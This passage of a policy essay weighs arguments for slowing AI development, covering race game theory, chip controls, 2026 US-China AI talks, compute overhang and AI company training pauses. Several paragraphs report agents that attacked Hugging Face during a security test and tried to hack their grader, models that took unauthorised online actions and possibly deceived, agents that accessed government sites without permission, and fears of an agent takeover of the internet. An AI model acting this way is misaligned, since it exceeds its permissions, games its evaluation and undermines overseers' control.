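The result depends heavily on the 50 percent spillover. If a rival ignores the research or can't use it, the rival gets no safer, and the side that gave up the race did so for nothing. Grace's essay includes this doubt in an imagined conversation with friends. The spillover also depends on the kind of work. A published method for testing models can help any developer, but a safeguard built for one company's product may help nobody else. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make developers more secretive, which would reduce the spillover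 when it was most useful.

Grace calls her models "flawed in many ways" and says plausible changes to many of their parameters can change the answer. She claims only that it is not obvious whether a country should go faster or slower. The example is about how to divide effort between safety and capability, so it supports a slowdown only where more safety work means slower progress. In Grace's second version, players choose their speed, but the amount of safety work is fixed in advance. The quotation doesn't come from that version.

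### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Defenders of competition can accept that AI is dangerous and still want to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead gives the United States "room to maneuver", because it could use part of the lead to work on safety at the most dangerous stage. Once it was clearly winning, he argued, it could offer China a deal that included safety rules, a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly wrote that companies in democracies must have better models than those in China "if we want to prevail".

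This is a serious alternative to Samuel's proposal because it also includes a slowdown, but puts it later, when it might do the most good. A country can slow down without falling behind only if it has a lead. But the plan requires a government to stop racing just when racing seems to be working. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do so, because it had shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe. They also object that China might attack before it lost, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

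Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that racing isn't even in a country's own interest. They begin with a standard arms race, in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only the other does. Only the order of these numbers matters. They lower the value of a race between both countries from 2 to 1 because racing raises the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because winning may not bring domination. Racing is then no longer better in every case, since if its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races.

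Restraint still has no advantage in their numbers. It does as well as racing against a cautious rival and worse against a racing one (0 instead of 1). Their argument therefore depends on a further claim, that holding back makes a rival substantially less likely to race. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. The disagreement with the Microsoft executive is then about how China would behave, which can't be settled with payoff tables.

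### Chip controls

Samuel also suggests that if China won't slow down voluntarily, the United States could force it to by restricting exports of the chips needed for advanced AI, as the Biden administration had begun to do. She warns that this might make diplomacy harder.

Chip controls alone would not slow AI down in the way Samuel wants, because they hold back China and leave the United States free to speed up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing partly as trying to slow a competitor's progress while avoiding limits on one's own. The controls would serve a general slowdown only if the United States used the time gained to move more carefully, as Aschenbrenner proposed.

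American policy has also been inconsistent. According to Rendall and colleagues, the government repeatedly loosened the controls and allowed exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. It tightened the controls again shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. Asia Times had reported in July that Chinese commentators expected that further restrictions would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. If they are right, each new restriction delays China less than the one before.

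Samuel's warning about diplomacy has partly come true. Chips remained one of the main unresolved disputes after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test the two countries' improved relations. But the meeting and the talks on AI went ahead.

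### What the two governments did

Samuel was right that the United States and China could talk about AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI the following May. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks went further in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government used "AI". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody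 had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could produce the safety spillover that Grace assumed, since each country would learn from the other's tests. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue came "without a commitment to slow AI development".

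In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). But the leaders did agree on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That extends the 2024 agreement beyond nuclear weapons, but it limits how armies use AI and leaves companies free to make it more capable.

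These events don't match what either the executive or Grace expected. The executive expected China to be the obstacle, but it was the American president who publicly rejected international rules. Grace imagined a United States that would gladly slow down if China did. Trump had said in September, according to The Straits Times, that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and his slogan, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese offer of a mutual slowdown might well have failed in Washington, even though Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that leading American developers were asking for outside restraint.

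There is little sign that China would have made such an offer. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But Chinese advisers rejected a slowdown on 2 December. Advisers don't set policy, but in 2023 the Microsoft executive had expected much the same answer.

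## Would its proposals slow AI, and would gradual progress be safer?

The last objection Samuel answers is that researchers need advanced AI before they can learn to make it safe. She sometimes heard it from people who build AI systems, including some who say they care a lot about safety. They compare the problem to road safety, arguing that people who travelled by horse and cart couldn't have written useful rules for a world of cars because they had no idea what that world would be like.

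Samuel's essay quotes a 2018 reply from Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Campbell thought that people who had only carts might still have come up with safety belts, roads closed to pedestrians, an agreement about which side to drive on, and signals for taking turns at busy junctions. Her examples counter the claim that early safety work is useless, but they don't show that it is enough, because engineers have to crash a car to learn how it crumples.

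Samuel's main answer is that AI in 2023 was already advanced enough to study. Cotra told her she would have been more sympathetic to the objection ten years earlier, before large language models existed. Grace said there was "heaps of research" to do on existing systems, starting with what happens inside them.

Grace's own 2022 list of arguments against slowing down includes a stronger version of the objection. Safety work may be most useful just before someone builds a dangerous system, so the best plan might be to get as close to that system as possible, then stop and do the work. Having plenty to study in 2023 doesn't answer this objection, because the results might not apply to later models.

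Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, takes much the same view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He calls for slowing AI down now but says the idea "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

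Events in 2026 partly support him. In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. According to Amodei, they sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. In August, the UK's AI safety institute reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test, and that some of their behaviour may have been deceptive (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Researchers could hardly have observed this behaviour in a 2023 chatbot.

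But safety researchers don't always need the next, larger model. After the July attack, OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Meanwhile, it used smaller runs to watch how models behaved and test its safeguards.

The objection was therefore stronger in 2023 than Samuel allowed. Amodei is not a neutral judge of that, though, since a slowdown then would have held back his own company. The objection is much weaker now. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks even an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

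### Three paths over 20 years

Samuel ends with an argument about how suddenly AI should advance. She supposes that we are 20 years away from transformative AI, which could automate all the human work needed to greatly speed up science, technology and the economy. She imagines three ways of getting there. Progress could surge over the next two years. Developers could stop all work on making AI more capable for 18 years, then surge for two. Or AI could improve gradually over the full 20 years.

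Cotra preferred gradual improvement and compared it to "flattening the curve" of Covid-19. Quarantine spread infections out so that hospitals could cope, and slower progress would give society time to adapt. The comparison explains the aim well, but hospitals could measure their capacity by counting beds, while nobody knows how much change from AI a society can absorb in a year.

The immediate surge differs from the other two paths in speed and date, so it may be worse simply because it leaves 18 years less to prepare. Comparing the long pause with gradual progress better tests whether steadiness matters, since both take 20 years. During the pause, researchers would spend 18 years studying the models of 2023 and only two studying everything that came later. With gradual progress, they could study each generation before the next one arrived. That is an advantage only if researchers can learn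 things from stronger models that they can't learn from weaker ones, which is a moderate form of the objection Samuel has just rejected.

Samuel gives a different reason for avoiding the long pause. Computers would keep improving during it, so AI might advance even faster afterwards than it did in 2023. Researchers call this a compute overhang.

The overhang could be very large. If the computing power that a fixed sum buys doubled every two years, the same money would buy 512 times as much after 18 years. Spending on chips could also rise. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* discusses a scenario in which the world's total computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2033 and 2040, doubling roughly every 13 months. At that rate, it would grow more than 100,000 times over 18 years. Developers could then skip many of the intermediate models that would have given people warning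 of problems.

The usual reply is that a pause would also reduce investment in chips, because companies buy many of them to train larger models. Some investment would continue, since people would still want chips for games, phones and existing AI systems. Developers would also have to catch up on 18 years of missing research into better training methods. And any government able to enforce such a long pause could presumably control how quickly companies used the accumulated hardware afterwards, so the surge in Samuel's second path would happen only if that control disappeared in year 18.

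Cotra's own ideal is for developers to halt for five to ten years, take a small step forward and halt again, which would allow only about two to four steps in 20 years. That isn't really steady progress either. Computing power that doubles every two years would grow nearly sixfold during a five-year halt and 32-fold during a ten-year one. Unless somebody also limited the size of each step, each halt would end in a smaller version of the surge she wants to avoid. One advantage of her plan over a fixed rate of progress is that each halt would last until safety researchers were no longer learning much from the existing models.

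### Samuel's proposals

Samuel proposes several ways to change the incentives that drive AI development. She takes two of them, regulation and more computing power for academics, from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 Anthropic paper. She also suggests stigma, restricted publication and more spending on safety.

National research clouds would give academics free or cheap computing power. University researchers don't profit from releasing a model quickly, so they could act as a counterweight to companies. Canada already had such a service, and a Stanford institute had proposed one for the United States, where the National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024. More academic research might improve safety and public understanding, but it would not reduce companies' computing power. It could easily speed AI up, because academics also discover ways to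 make models more capable.

If the public came to see some AI work as reckless, stigma would hurt the reputations of companies doing it, which would be shamed instead of celebrated. Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Adopting a practice that takes time could slow a company down, but the pressure to adopt it depends on applicants, customers or investors caring enough to go elsewhere.

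Public attitudes in the industry have changed since Samuel called a slowdown "practically taboo". Amodei published his call for one on 12 September 2026, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against the idea two days earlier.

Under the proposal for regulation, companies, academics, civil society and governments would first agree on voluntary good practice, which governments would then turn into standards and law. Such rules would slow AI if they made developers finish safety work before training or releasing a model, but only requiring them to publish a report would barely delay them. One voluntary practice is now partway through this process. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators almost the same access as its employees.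 The White House has since advocated similar steps across the industry, and he now wants the law to require them.

Grace suggested that journals could certify some results without printing them, and OpenAI predicted in its charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. Publishing less would mainly slow developers who rely on others' discoveries. The company that made a discovery could continue at full speed, and outsiders would find it harder to see what the company was doing.

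Ding told Samuel that investing in safety was in companies' interest, because it would prevent a public backlash and make their profits last longer. Safety work slows AI when it uses people and computing power that would otherwise go toward making models more capable. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. But safety research can also speed AI up, because a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for a larger model.

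Regulation is the only one of these proposals that could directly limit the most capable models, but Samuel doesn't say what the rules should require. She doesn't specify the level of capability at which developers must stop, who would make them stop, or how to check that they had.

### The six-month letter

The open letter that appeared two days after her essay was more specific. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said that outsiders must be able to verify the halt, and that governments should impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. It did not explain how to measure whether an unfinished model was more powerful than GPT-4, or how inspectors would find out that a company was training one.

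The compute overhang is a weak argument against the letter. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by only about 19 percent in six months. A better argument is that six months was too short for much safety research, even if researchers had known what to do with the time. Critics also feared that careful companies would stop while others, including Chinese ones, carried on.

Some doubted the signatories' motives as well. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. No leading developer announced that it would stop.

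### A plan to delay superintelligence

The most ambitious proposal of 2026 extends the delay from months to a decade. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend that the American and Chinese governments agree to postpone superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise arrive in their scenario, to 2040. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose previous scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that a race to build superintelligence would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

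Unlike Samuel's proposals, the plan would have the major powers sign a deal and verify each other's compliance, while several companies in several countries slowly made their systems more capable. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outside groups could check their work (Axios' *First look*). The AI Futures Project's full scenario, *AI 2040*, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This is almost the reverse of restricted publication. Secrecy can slow the spread of an idea, but countries that have agreed to slow down together need to know what the others are doing.

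The plan also deliberately creates a compute overhang. Software progress stops around 2030, just before AI could begin to improve itself very quickly, but countries keep building computers. According to Forethought, total computing power rises about 100-fold by 2033 and about 10,000-fold in total by 2040. The extra computing power could help researchers make AI safer, but if the deal collapsed, AI could improve itself much faster than it could have in 2030.

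Samuel's worry about a long pause thus applies to the most detailed plan for the kind of slowdown she wanted. Limiting chips as well as software would reduce the danger, but it would also remove some computing power that might help with safety research. Kokotajlo doesn't expect governments to follow the plan, but he thinks it is still worth recommending what would be good.

### What the companies did in 2026

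OpenAI was the first leading developer to stop some of its training that year. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it suspended reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). It stopped training its most advanced models again in September, after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. It also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

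Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, companies would let embedded evaluators check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He had changed his mind about the pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet.

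On 30 November, Amodei (2026) added proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the law to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also let the government block a dangerous model from being released or trained. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait of its own.

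Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

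The delay looks much smaller when measured against the arrival of dangerous AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. His model probably underestimates the effect a little, he writes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects more from the waiting periods:

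| Waiting period before a new model helps to build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that developers keep waiting after every new model. But Amodei and Lifland don't really contradict each other, because a company that waits six weeks can lose much of its lead over its rivals while hardly changing when somebody builds dangerous AI. So a delay by one company is a poor substitute for a rule that covers every company.

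Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore a deal with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He had compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14-day waits, he changed the lower speed to 85. If the most dangerous level were six model generations away, as he supposes for illustration, the waits would total 84 days.

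In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI says companies should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first limit based on whether people can still monitor what models do.

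This resembles Cotra's series of steps, but with evidence of safety instead of five to ten years of waiting. OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls it a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That goes too far, because a limit that may loosen later can still restrict a company today. But no company has to change its plans until someone sets a limit.

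### Do these calls serve the companies?

Companies can benefit from calling for caution. A company might announce a delay in the name of safety to hide a training run that has gone badly, and some internet users raised this possibility when OpenAI paused training in August. As 刘 points out, it is hard for anyone outside OpenAI to tell whether safety was the real reason. Companies that call their product dangerous also advertise how powerful it is. An agreed slowdown could also keep the leading companies ahead. Amodei openly says that a coordinated one would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

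Anthropic's delay doesn't seem to have frightened off investors. The company announced it less than two weeks after its stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it fits Ding's view that caution and profit can go together.

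Other evidence counts against the charge. OpenAI held back training in August while its investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's, and it says the September halt had "a real competitive cost". Amodei also takes positions that a company trying only to shield itself would oppose. He wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he says obeying safety rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

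Amodei argues that a careful company at the front can draw the others into a "Race to the Top" on safety, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. This criticism doesn't depend on bad motives. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the safety improvements justify the acceleration.
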